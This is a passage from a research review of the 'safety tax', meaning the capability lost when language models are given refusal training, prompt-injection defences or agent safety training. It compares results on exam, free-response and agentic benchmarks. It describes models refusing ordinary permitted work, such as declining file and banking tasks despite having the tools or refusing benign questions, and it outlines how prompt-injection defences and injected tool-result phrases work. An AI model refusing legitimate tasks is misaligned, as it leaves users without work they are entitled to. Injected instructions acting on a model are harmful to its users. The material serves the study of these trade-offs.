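Other recent work reports almost no loss of ability. With SAVeR², Sun and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics, coding and knowledge benchmarks within 0.7 points of its starting value, and raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average by 0.5 points. Some individual scores changed more. The smaller model lost 6.0 points on a coding benchmark, and the larger lost 3.1 points on MMLU while gaining on three of the four tests with written answers. SAVeR² also protects only the kinds of reasoning in its training mix, which included mathematics, coding and general questions but no tasks that use tools.

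Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report a "minimal safety tax" from adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the text on which a model first learns language. This is not safety training in the sense used here. Average performance fell by 2 to 4 points across seven benchmarks. In all three versions of the experiment, scores fell further on the choice tests than on the written ones. When the documents ran through the whole of training, scores fell by an average of 8 points on the three choice tests and 2 points on the four written tests. Lin and colleagues saw the reverse early in their run. However, Tice and colleagues were unable to repeat the training with different random seeds, and the models scored only about 11% on one of the written tests to begin with, which left little room for a fall.

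Some people go further and argue that alignment can make models more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on an online forum, uses RLHF as its main example. It argues that GPT-4 is safer and far more useful with RLHF than without it, and that companies adopted the technique because it made their products better. It also cites OpenAI's o1, which improved at multi-step problems and resisted attempts to extract harmful answers.

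A reader of the essay objected that RLHF trains a model to be both helpful and harmless, because raters prefer replies with both qualities, and that the gain may come entirely from the helpfulness training. The reader argued that the model would probably be at least as capable if raters ignored harmlessness. The essay's defenders replied that a technique invented for safety should still be called a safety technique if it also improves performance. That may be a fair point about research strategy, but it does not show the effect of training a model to refuse. Comparing GPT-4 with its base version does not show that effect either, because the two differ in much more than safety.

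### Retention on choice tests alone

A method can also appear harmless because of the tests its developers choose. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to make refusals harder to remove. They find the neurons that a model's refusals depend on most, switch them off in stages while training the model to refuse without them, and then restore them. Their method, ABS-Align, starts from models that have already had safety training, so their tests measure any ability lost in an additional round.

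Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested the general ability of four small open models on ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, MMLU and HellaSwag. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, but truthfulness is close to what alignment training aims at, so the gain is weak evidence about ordinary skills. On the other four tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3.0, with an average loss of about 0.6. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko conclude that their method largely preserves general capabilities.

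All five benchmarks are choice tests. Their results make a large loss of factual knowledge or everyday inference unlikely, and in a separate test the models rarely refused harmless requests. But the benchmark results do not rule out a loss that appears only when a model has to write out a long solution, produce working code or carry out a series of actions. SecAlign would have looked as harmless as ABS-Align if judged by MMLU alone, despite its collapse on AgentDojo. The same problem affects Canale's experiment on the effort needed to correct models of different sizes, which accepts a correction as long as MMLU accuracy stays within 2 points of its starting value.

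### The pattern across formats

If safety training damages a single underlying ability, scores should fall in every format sensitive enough to show it, including under forced-choice scoring. When the content is matched, multiple-choice and free-response scores should fall by similar proportions after correction for chance, unless the model has also become worse at ruling out wrong options. Agentic scores should usually fall more, because errors compound across steps.

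Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model comes close to this pattern. After DirectRefusal training, it lost far fewer points on GPQA than on MATH500, but its GPQA score had started only 14.9 points above chance and fell almost to chance. The model lost 95% of its above-chance score on GPQA, 92% on the ten-option test MMLU-Pro, 87% on MATH500 and 67% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written answers.

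The agreement does not hold at the larger size. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with the same number of passes and the same learning rate as Huang and colleagues. GPQA scores fell by nearly the same amount in both studies, 24.7 points in the newer one and 23.2 in the older, but MATH500 scores fell by 18.2 points in the newer study and 42.8 in the older. In the newer study, GPQA, the multiple-choice test, lost by far the largest share of its score, 70% after allowing for chance, compared with 20% for MATH500. Because two runs of nominally the same training differed this much, it is unsafe to rank the formats from either one.

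Some of the scores are too low for lost ability to explain. After training on a third dataset, R1-ACT, the smaller model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Picking letters at random would score about 10%, so many of the model's replies cannot have contained a usable choice. The problem began before safety training, when the model scored 28.7%, half the score of an ordinary chat model of the same size. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Replies that ran out of tokens may partly explain the low scores, and so may refusals.

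The tables thus show that reasoning models lose ability, sometimes severely, when researchers fine-tune them on stock refusals, and that the loss appears in both multiple-choice and written tests. They do not establish that the loss is equal in the two formats, because none of these studies asked the same questions in both. The models of Xie and colleagues could also reason at length before choosing an option, which makes their multiple-choice tests more like free response than forced-choice scoring. The studies of reasoning models did not include agentic tasks.

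## The view that safety training withholds answers the model still has

A refusal and a wrong answer both score zero on most benchmarks, so a lower score after safety training does not necessarily mean the model knows less. Safety training may leave the model's knowledge intact and only make it refuse more often. The loss would then appear in question formats that allow refusals but not under forced-choice scoring, which cannot record them.

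A refusal lowers the score only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly, so the size of the loss depends on which questions the model refuses. Suppose a model would answer 80 of 100 harmless questions correctly, and training makes it refuse 10 of the 100. If it refuses at random, it loses 8 correct answers on average. It loses 10 if it would have answered all the refused questions correctly, and none if it would have answered them all incorrectly. Training that makes a model refuse only questions it would have answered incorrectly could therefore raise its refusal rate without lowering its score.

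The explanation also requires models to over-refuse often enough to account for the drop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on benign prompts about sensitive subjects. Zahraei and colleagues found much higher rates in opinion surveys, where instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. Models often decline to give personal opinions, so these rates probably overstate how often they would refuse mathematics or science exam questions.

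### Reading an answer at the moment of refusal

The same study provides the most direct evidence that a refusing model may still have an answer. Zahraei and colleagues asked 26 models 864 survey questions and compared the replies with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive because safety training often targets their subjects, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

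When a model refused, the researchers went back to the first token of its reply. They took the probabilities that the model had given to the valid answers, for instance 1 to 4, and rescaled them to add up to one. Forced-choice scoring would keep only the most probable answer, but Zahraei and colleagues averaged over all of them to get a predicted answer ŷ. They compared it with the average human answer y in the relevant country:

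agreement = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (highest answer − lowest answer)

For example, probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for the answers 1 to 4 give an average of 3.0. If people in that country average 2.7, the agreement is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.90.

On the sensitive questions, agreement with the surveys averaged 0.718 when models refused and 0.690 when they answered. The refused answers agreed better in 19 of 23 alignment-trained models, but had no reliable advantage on less sensitive questions. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly blocks answers at the point of output and does not erase them.

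They also tested OLMo-32B, an open model with a published version from each stage of training:

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Agreement on questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference optimisation | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

From supervised fine-tuning onwards, refusals almost quadrupled while agreement on the answered questions did not fall. But the base model already failed to answer 20.5% of the sensitive questions, so refusals rose by only 15 percentage points over the whole training sequence. The training stages also teach general skills, so the increase cannot be attributed to safety training alone.

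Agreement on answered questions can also rise when a model has lost knowledge, because the set of answered questions changes as refusals increase. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Training then lowers the number it could get right to 70, but also makes it refuse 20 of the 30 it would get wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 87.5%, although it could answer fewer of the original 100 correctly. Zahraei and colleagues checked for this in the smaller OLMo-7B by using only questions that all four versions had answered. Agreement still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference optimisation. The change in which questions were answered therefore does not explain the whole improvement in that model, but the check leaves out every question that any version refused.

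### From a hidden preference to intact knowledge

The comparison between refused and answered questions has a similar problem, because models refuse some questions more often than others. When Zahraei and colleagues compared refusals and answers to the same question, the refused answers had a statistically significant advantage of 0.025. This grew to 0.030 when they excluded replies that might not have been real refusals. But both figures are less than a tenth of a step on a four-point scale, and the replies to each question still came from different models and concerned different countries.

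Agreement with a survey is also an odd measure of knowledge, because a model can score well by being uncertain. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question, coded 1 for yes and 2 for no, so that the human average is 1.4. A model that gives "yes" a 99% probability has an average of 1.01 and an agreement of 0.61. A model with no information about the answer, which splits its probability evenly, has an average of 1.5 and an agreement of 0.90. If models are less certain when they refuse, their agreement could rise without any hidden knowledge.

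Zahraei and colleagues also compared the full distributions of answers, and the refused answers were again closer to the human responses. The problem remains, since an even split is also closer to 60–40 than a 99–1 split is. They also ran a better test, which checks whether the refused answers fit the country named in the prompt more closely than they fit other countries, and found only a weak match for most models.

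The result is also fragile. Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, which produced a wider set of 222 that included the original 29. On this set, the average advantage of the refused answers disappeared. Zahraei and colleagues take this to mean that models withhold answers only on the subjects that safety training targets most directly. It could also mean that the finding depends on a few questions that the researchers picked themselves. In one model, reversing the option labels changed the agreement on a question by 0.147 on average. The changes went in both directions, but their net effect was still 0.070, nearly three times the advantage of the refused answers.

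The best evidence for withholding comes from a change of wording. Models refused fewer sensitive questions when the prompt asked how an average citizen would respond than when it asked them to imagine being one (17.6% against 24.1%). Under the new wording, the refused answers agreed less well with the surveys than the answers given. Zahraei and colleagues had predicted this reversal. If the new wording gets models to give good answers they had been withholding, the remaining refusals should be on questions where they have no good answer. A refusal alone therefore does not show whether the model knows the answer.

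The study gives good reason to think that some models still favour a sensible option when they refuse to answer. It is weaker evidence that safety training leaves knowledge intact. Showing that would require comparing forced-choice scores on the same factual questions before and after training. Zahraei and colleagues think that training probably both suppresses answers and partly alters what the model has learned.

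### Safety habits learned in open-ended chat

Over-refusal might not lower multiple-choice scores, even when the model writes its own answer. If a model learns to refuse only from open-ended conversations, the habit may not carry over to exam questions with options. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, found an early sign that safety behavior can differ between the two formats. They gave 14 chat models matched safety questions that required either writing a harmless reply or picking the safe option. Baichuan2-13B wrote a safe reply to every open-ended question but picked the safe option only 45% of the time.

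The models could handle multiple choice in general. On 100 science questions asked in both formats, they averaged 76.2% on multiple choice and 81.5% on free response. Wang, Teng and colleagues concluded that many models had memorised the style of a safe reply without learning what makes a reply safe.

Some of the gap may come from strict marking. The researchers repeated each multiple-choice safety question with the options in different positions, and a model passed only if it chose correctly every time. A model that always picked the first option would fail every question. The science averages also combine very different results from individual models. Vicuna-7B scored 24 points higher in free response than in multiple choice, and InternLM-7B scored 18 points lower.

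Wang, Teng and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, ChatGLM2 and MOSS, on safe answers to the open-ended questions. Multiple-choice scores rose 12 points for ChatGLM2 and fell 4 for MOSS, changes the researchers call almost negligible. But ChatGLM2 gained only 14.7 points on the open-ended questions, where it reached 100%, so its safety training carried over to multiple choice reasonably well. MOSS gained 5.3 points on open-ended questions and lost 4 on multiple choice, a difference of only a few answers.

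These are old models, and the study measured safety, not ordinary ability. Some models also refuse multiple-choice questions. Llama2-7b-Chat refused all of MMLU's "moral scenarios" questions when it wrote its answers, so an examiner can't assume that a model will attempt a question just because it comes with options.

### Three ways to score a refusal

When a model refuses a question, the examiner can count the refusal as wrong, exclude the question as missing data, or report refusals separately. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 harmless questions correctly before safety training, gets 16 wrong and refuses 4. After training, it gets 66 right and 22 wrong, and refuses 12.

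| Treatment of refusals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80.0% | 66.0% | −14.0 points |
| Missing | 83.3% (80 of 96) | 75.0% (66 of 88) | −8.3 points |
| Own category | 80 right, 16 wrong, 4 refused | 66 right, 22 wrong, 12 refused | 14 fewer right, 6 more wrong, 8 more refused |

Only the last row shows that refusals cannot account for the whole loss. After training, the model could have answered at most 78 questions correctly, counting all 12 it refused. Before training it could have answered at least 80, so its ability fell by at least 2 points. It could have fallen by as much as 18 if the model could have correctly answered all 4 questions it refused before training and none of the 12 it refused afterwards.

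Psychometricians face the same choice when people skip questions. The correction for guessing described earlier ignores skipped questions. If the questions in the example have four options, the corrected score falls from 74.7 to 58.7, a loss of 16 points. Giving a quarter of a point for each refusal and then stretching the scale gives the same scores. Without the stretching, the score falls from 81 to 69, a loss of 12 points.

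All these rules assume some value for a refused question. Let R be the number of right answers, O the number of refusals and N the number of questions. The score is then

(R + cO)/N

where c is the credit for each refusal. Counting refusals as wrong sets c to zero, and the correction for guessing sets it to the chance of a lucky guess. Leaving refusals out sets c to the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

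Giving people the credit expected from guessing on questions they skip is often reasonable, because they tend to skip questions they cannot answer. A safety-trained model may instead refuse because of the subject, whether or not it knows the answer. If so, its usual accuracy is a better estimate of c. But if it refuses mainly when it is unsure, c should be lower. The choice of scoring rule therefore depends on whether we assume the model is withholding knowledge. Forced-choice scoring of the refused questions would measure c, but only for a multiple-choice version of each question.

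These choices affect published results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, Anthropic reports a score of 79.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, while the public leaderboard lists 76.2%. Anthropic attributes the difference to runs that produced no output, which the leaderboard counts as failures.

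Counting refusals separately still misses some withholding. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models often gave safe answers that were not refusals after ordinary instruction fine-tuning. A safety-trained model could similarly answer a harmless medical question without refusing but leave out the dose. An examiner would mark the answer incomplete, and the loss would look like a lack of knowledge.

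### The same weights with and without safeguards

Two of Anthropic's recent releases, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have identical weights, so Fable 5's knowledge is certain to be intact. Fable 5, the version for general use, adds classifiers that look for requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the system can pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 shows how withholding alone affects scores, though the classifiers are not safety training because they change no weights.

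On most of the tests Anthropic ran on both versions, the safeguards made little difference. Fable 5 scored 95.0% and Mythos 5 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software. Both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, where they operate a computer. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 88.0%. The safeguards sent 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8.

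Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% on this test by itself. If the blocked attempts had been typical, the mixture of the two models should have scored about 87%, so chance or harder tasks among the blocked attempts may explain the rest of the drop. Without a substitute model, if every blocked attempt had counted as a failure and the others had succeeded 88% of the time, Fable 5 would have scored about 70%. The safeguards would then have lowered its score by 18 points instead of 4.

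With the next release, the score on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 60.9% without the safeguards and 55.8% with them, a gap of 5.1 points, or about two standard errors. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero wherever the safeguards intervened, but on other benchmarks a substitute model usually took over, so differences between benchmarks partly reflect what happens after a refusal. The number of steps also matters. When teams of agents reconstructed computer programs, the substitute completed less than 1% of the turns but was involved in 72% of the runs.

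These paired results all come from agentic tests. For GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, Anthropic's June card gives only the score without the added safeguards, 94.1%. Single questions can also trigger the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8 instead, most of them science questions.

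OpenAI has also tested versions of a model with and without safety measures, mainly to assess risk. For o1, it ran a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge on versions from before and after mitigation. Both scored above the median expert (57%) but no higher than the experts' consensus answers (80%). The *o3 mini system card* uses the version from before mitigation for an overall risk rating, and the *deep research system card* compares how well two versions resist injected instructions. None of these comparisons measures a safety tax, because they do not test performance on ordinary tasks.

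### Whether a withheld answer is a lost capability

A withheld answer is lost to the user. A doctor who asks for a potassium dose and receives a refusal has no dose, whatever probabilities the model gave to the options. Sun and colleagues' definition of performance fits this view because it scores the response the model produces. A test that ignores refusals can also miss which users go without answers. Zahraei and colleagues found that models agreed best with the surveys on sensitive questions about Palestine but also refused those questions most often.

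There are still good reasons to measure ability separately from refusal. A developer who mistakes refusals for ignorance may train a model on facts it has already learned instead of changing what it refuses. On dangerous subjects, the same mistake would make the model seem safer than it is. Anthropic accordingly uses the version without the added safeguards to measure underlying capability, and the version with them to measure what the public gets. The consequences for users also differ, because someone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while someone who gets a confident wrong dose may not notice the error.

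According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluators of Fable 5 tried to measure the model by itself, while others included refusals and substitute answers because users would encounter them. Both measurements are legitimate, but the safety tax is a drop in performance on ordinary tasks, so it has to include refusals of harmless requests. If free-response scores fall by 8 points and forced-choice scores stay the same, users have lost 8 points of performance, and the format-by-training interaction is real even if the model has lost no knowledge.

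## The view that multi-step tasks show losses that single questions miss

A model can know that a patient needs 40 mEq of potassium, be willing to say so, and still fail to place the order. An agent has to name one of the available tools and supply its arguments in a format the software can read, perhaps ten times in a row. Exam questions don't test whether a model can do this. If safety training makes a model unable or reluctant to act, its MMLU score may stay the same even though the model has become useless for office work.

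This view goes further than saying that small losses compound over many steps, because single questions may show no loss at all. The fullest case for it is *The Autonomy Tax*, in which Shawn Li and Yue Zhao tested three defences against prompt injection on small open models.

### Ninety-seven tasks, ten steps each

Li and Zhao used 97 AgentDojo tasks involving office files, messaging, banking and travel. The model has ten steps to finish each task. At each step, it receives the user's request and a record of its earlier actions and their results, then writes the next action. The three defences are SecAlign, its successor Meta SecAlign, and StruQ, which trains a model to take instructions only from a marked part of the prompt and to treat the rest as data.

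| Model | Defence | Valid first action | First step refused | First step malformed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
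| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

With SecAlign, both models refused nearly half of the tasks at the first step, before reading any file or web page that could contain an attack. When Li and Zhao asked the Llama model to find a quarterly report in a folder, it replied that it could not interact with file systems, although the prompt listed the tools for doing so. StruQ caused few refusals but many actions the software could not use.

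Meta SecAlign seems to have lost almost no capability. The 1.0-point difference amounts to a single task. However, Li and Zhao compared a defended Llama-3.1 model with an undefended Llama-3 model, so the result doesn't show how the same model performed before and after training. Meta SecAlign is also designed for software that puts tool results in a separate type of message. When Li and Zhao did this, the model completed 89.7% of the tasks.

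### How a refusal becomes a timeout

Li and Zhao explain many of the lost tasks by a loop between the model and the software that runs it:

1. The model refuses, or writes an action that the software cannot parse.
2. The software treats this as a recoverable error. (A wrong final answer would have ended the run.)
3. It tells the model that the last attempt failed, asks for another approach and calls the model again.
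4. Each attempt uses up one of the ten steps. If the model keeps refusing, the task times out.

Retries do not help when the model reacts to something that stays in the prompt, such as the fact that the task involves files. The loop can also begin partway through a task. For example, Li and Zhao asked Mistral with SecAlign to move $500 to savings if the account held more than $1,000. The model checked the balance, saw $1,247.50, and then declined nine times in a row to proceed with financial transactions.

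The effect of the loop varied greatly between models. Llama with StruQ failed at the first step on 75 of the 97 tasks but timed out on only 19, so it recovered from at least 56 of those failures. Llama with SecAlign refused 46 tasks at the first step and timed out on 35. Mistral with SecAlign started 52 tasks with a valid action but completed only one task, so at least 51 of its failures came later, and first-step failures explain little of its low completion rate.

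### Doubts about these figures

The completion rates in *The Autonomy Tax* may mostly show how often a model finished, whether or not its result was correct. The paper defines a completed task as one that the agent finishes with a correct result, yet the completion and timeout rates add up to 100% for every model. No model would ever have finished with a wrong answer, which is hard to believe of models this small. The undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama also scored 86.6%, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 59.8% on AgentDojo for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Llama with StruQ completed 40 tasks within two steps, although only 22 tasks had a valid first action. At least 18 tasks therefore ended with a final answer right after a failed first step, without any successful tool use. If the rates do mostly show whether a model finished, StruQ's recovery is less impressive than it looks.

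Li and Zhao also added an attack-like phrase to each tool result with 30% probability, to test whether the models reacted to suspicious wording. Completion rates therefore depend on both the models' ability to do the task and their response to an apparent attack. The first step is unaffected because it comes before any tool result.

The malformed actions could reflect a mismatch between model and software. StruQ, as Li and Zhao implement it, surrounds instructions with XML tags, and a model that learned to write such tags around its actions would produce output that software expecting a bare command could not read. Li and Zhao say in an appendix that their software removes the tags before reading an action, which rules out this simplest kind of mismatch. They also inspected the invalid outputs by hand and found mostly refusals, broken structure and actions that did not fit the required schema,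 but they give no counts. A schema violation may still come from a model that selects the right tool but uses the wrong notation. Further training on correctly formatted actions, or software that forces the output into the schema, would help distinguish notation errors from a loss of capability.

The SecAlign results also depend on unusual training data. In Chen and colleagues' recipe, the preferred response does what the user asked. Li and Zhao describe 30,000 training pairs of their own and give an example in which the user asks for the contents of a file that contains an injected command. In the preferred response, the model says it cannot execute instructions from the file and warns of an attack, but does not do the task. If that example is typical, the training data could explain why the model learned to refuse file operations, and the 47% refusal rate may not apply to SecAlign as originally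 designed.

### What the single-question tests recorded

The inventors of these defences had reported little loss of ability in tests that did not involve tools. *StruQ* (2024) measured usefulness on 805 single prompts, as the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to a reference model's. *SecAlign* (2024) used prompts from the same collection and, according to Chen and colleagues, reported a negligible drop.

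Such a win rate can hide a loss even on single prompts. If the reference model writes poor answers, a model whose answers fall from excellent to adequate will still win most comparisons. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* and recommend comparing answers with known correct ones, on tasks such as grammar correction, spam detection and MMLU. When they re-evaluated models trained with StruQ and SecAlign, they found substantial losses of general ability. So part of the contrast between the apparent lack of harm on single questions and the severe losses on agentic tasks came from a weak measure of single-question performance.

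### One exam score, very different agents

The best evidence that exam questions can miss a loss on agentic tasks comes from Chen and colleagues. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with several versions of the SecAlign recipe. In some versions, the injected instruction always came at the end of the data, and in others it came at the start about half the time. They also varied which model wrote the example responses. The table includes AlpacaEval2, which tests written answers, and WASP, which tests web navigation.

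| Injection position | Writer of responses | MMLU | GPQA | AlpacaEval2 | AgentDojo | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence training | – | 86.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| End only | The model itself | 82.1% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 15.5% | 48.6% |
| Start or end | The model itself | 85.9% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 84.5% | 59.5% |
| Start or end | An older OpenAI model | 85.9% | 50.5% | 40.6% | 15.5% | 48.6% |
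| Start or end | GPT-5 | 85.8% | 49.5% | 45.5% | 57.7% | 59.5% |

The last three versions differ by at most 0.1 points on MMLU but by as much as 69 points on AgentDojo. The version trained on the older model's responses lost 3.6 points on AlpacaEval2, the written test, which is a weak sign of the loss on AgentDojo.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for why the end-only version fails. If the injected instruction always comes last in training, the model can learn to ignore the last instruction without learning to distinguish users from attackers. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after a system message with general instructions, so the model ignores the request. For instance, when the user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model returned an empty reply.

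This mechanism doesn't require several steps. The fault is in how the model reads the prompt's arrangement of instructions, so the model fails immediately and would probably also fail a single exam question arranged the same way. The fault was clearest in the agentic test, but scores also fell on the exam benchmarks, by 4.2 points on MMLU and 11.1 on GPQA.

A result from one agentic benchmark is also a poor guide to the size of the loss on another. The original SecAlign recipe lowered this model's score by 53.6 points on AgentDojo but by only 16.3 on WASP.

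### The dispute over AgentAlign

The defences above teach models to ignore injected instructions. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead wanted agents to refuse harmful requests from their own users. They built a dataset of 18,749 examples, in which harmful requests are followed by refusals and harmless ones by complete records of successful tool use. They tested ordinary performance on the 176 harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful agentic tasks with harmless counterparts.

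On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, Ministral-8B's average score fell from 69.1% to 63.3%, while Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 53.4% to 64.2% and Functionary's from 45.9% to 53.5%. Refusals explain only a little of Ministral's drop. They rose to 2.8% of tasks for Ministral, 5.7% for Qwen and 12.5% for Functionary. AgentHarm gives partial credit, and Ministral still completed 35.8% of tasks perfectly, the same as before, so its average fell because it earned less partial credit on the other tasks.

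Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on the same dataset and got a very different result. The model largely stopped calling tools, and its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 17.0% on the multi-turn part of BFCL (the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard), which checks whether a series of actions leaves a simulated system in the right state. On API-Bank, which compares a model's tool calls with reference calls, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 64.8%.

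Sun, Liu and Weng say that Zhang and colleagues missed the loss because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are too easy, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen3-4B lost 20.8 points on API-Bank, which was not hard for it either, since it started at 85.6%. The two groups also trained different models. AgentAlign's tool-use examples came from Mistral-Large, and a newer model such as Qwen3-4B may lose more by imitating them than Qwen-2.5-7B did. Neither group ran the other's tests on its own models, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the benchmark and how much from the model.

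The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. AgentAlign builds harmful and harmless requests from the same sequences of actions, much as AgentHarm pairs its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed the harmless examples from the training data, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%. The full dataset's net gain on AgentHarm thus seems to combine a loss from learning to refuse with a larger gain from practice at similar tasks. That practice may have helped less on BFCL.

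An experiment without any safety training suggests that models can stop using tools without losing the ability to use them. Sun, Liu and Weng gave the unmodified Qwen3-4B a conversation history of 20 ordinary requests, with its real responses replaced by short agreeable phrases such as "Sure, I can help." Its API-Bank score fell from 84.9% to 66.9%, nearly as low as after AgentAlign training, although it had only seen a pattern of replying in words. Its BFCL score fell only from 66.0% to 53.0%, so the same habit would have to be much stronger to account for the 47-point loss after training.

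### Gains on one test and losses on another

Reinforcement learning produced a similar split. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. One version learned to handle threats from users, and another learned to handle threats from both users and tools.

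| Model | Training | BFCL | BFCL-Live | Researchers' own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 95.3% | 75.2% | 56.0% |
| 7B | User threats | 84.3% | 54.7% | 97.0% |
| 7B | User and tool threats | 91.3% | 54.7% | 92.5% |
| 14B | None | 95.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| 14B | User threats | 68.5% | 32.2% | 92.5% |
| 14B | User and tool threats | 67.3% | 42.2% | 94.6% |

Sha and colleagues conclude that the training does not significantly harm general performance, citing the 7B model's 4-point loss on BFCL, which is the smallest loss in the table. The 14B model lost 27 or 28 points on BFCL, and both models lost at least 20 points on BFCL-Live. All four trained models improved on the researchers' own test, which uses harmless requests from the same project that inspired the training environment.

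These losses may also occur in short tasks. An untrained 7B model that scores 95% on BFCL is probably making single calls, since Qwen3-4B started at only 64% on the multi-turn part. Some of the loss may also come from models asking for confirmation, if BFCL counts these requests as missing calls.

### Is the tax an artefact of scoring refusals?

Li and Zhao (2026) have since argued in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that the alignment tax is "an artifact, not a price". They object to tests that record only whether an agent refuses malicious requests and complies with harmless ones. They want separate measures of whether an action accomplishes what the user wants, stays within the authority the user granted, and is free of an attacker's control. They argue that a single refusal score creates a trade-off between usefulness and resistance that an agent could in principle avoid.

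Their objection is valid for safety scores, but it does not account for the losses in this section. AgentDojo and BFCL measure whether an agent does its job, and those scores fell. A test that only records whether a model refuses or complies can hide such a loss. Llama with StruQ refused only 8.2% of first steps, so the other 91.8% would count as compliance on such a test, even though only 22.7% of its first actions were valid.

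The argument is partly right, because resistance to attacks need not reduce performance. When Chen and colleagues applied Meta SecAlign to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, its AgentDojo score rose and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. This result counts against Li and Zhao's larger thesis that training cannot make agents safe and that developers should instead have separate software check each action against the user's permissions. Such checks would not change the model's weights and so would avoid the safety tax, though they could still block legitimate actions.

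### Recipe, difficulty or format

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a controlled comparison that suggests the loss depends on the training recipe. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to operate a computer from screenshots and tested it on OSWorld, allowing up to 50 steps per task. Every version had the same number of training steps, but the mix of examples differed. The examples showed ordinary tasks, refusals, or the agent avoiding a hazard such as a fake website and then finishing the job.

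Kang and colleagues found that an agent trained on ordinary tasks alone had a success rate of 49.0%. Adding both refusal and hazard examples gave 49.7%. When they replaced the hazard examples with more refusals, the success rate fell 6.5 points to 43.2%, while the rate of avoiding attacks stayed at about 66%. Adding only hazard examples gave the highest success rate, 53.2%, but the agent then avoided only 13% of attacks.

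The model, the benchmark and the format were the same throughout, so none of them can explain these differences. The same reasoning applies to the much larger differences between the recipes of Chen and colleagues. Whether there is a large safety tax depends largely on the recipe, and an agentic format does not produce one by itself.

Difficulty probably affects the size of the loss, but these studies do not isolate its effect. After AgentAlign training, Qwen3-4B kept 76% of its score on API-Bank and 27% on BFCL. Task length alone could explain this gap if steps fail independently and BFCL tasks have about five times as many steps as API-Bank tasks. BFCL also scores results differently and was already harder for the model before the training.

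Multi-step tasks can expose faults that exam questions barely test, such as ignoring the last instruction or answering in words when the task calls for an action. Single-question scores are therefore not reliable evidence that an agent has kept its abilities. However, none of these studies gave a model the same problems both as questions and as tasks to carry out, so it is unclear how much of the loss is specific to agentic tasks.

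## The view that scoring and prompting create much of the difference

A model can lose points on a test without getting worse at the task. Every benchmark score depends on a scorer, the program or judge model that marks the model's text right or wrong. After safety training, a model may add a warning before its answer, give a longer explanation or drop a phrase that the scorer looks for.

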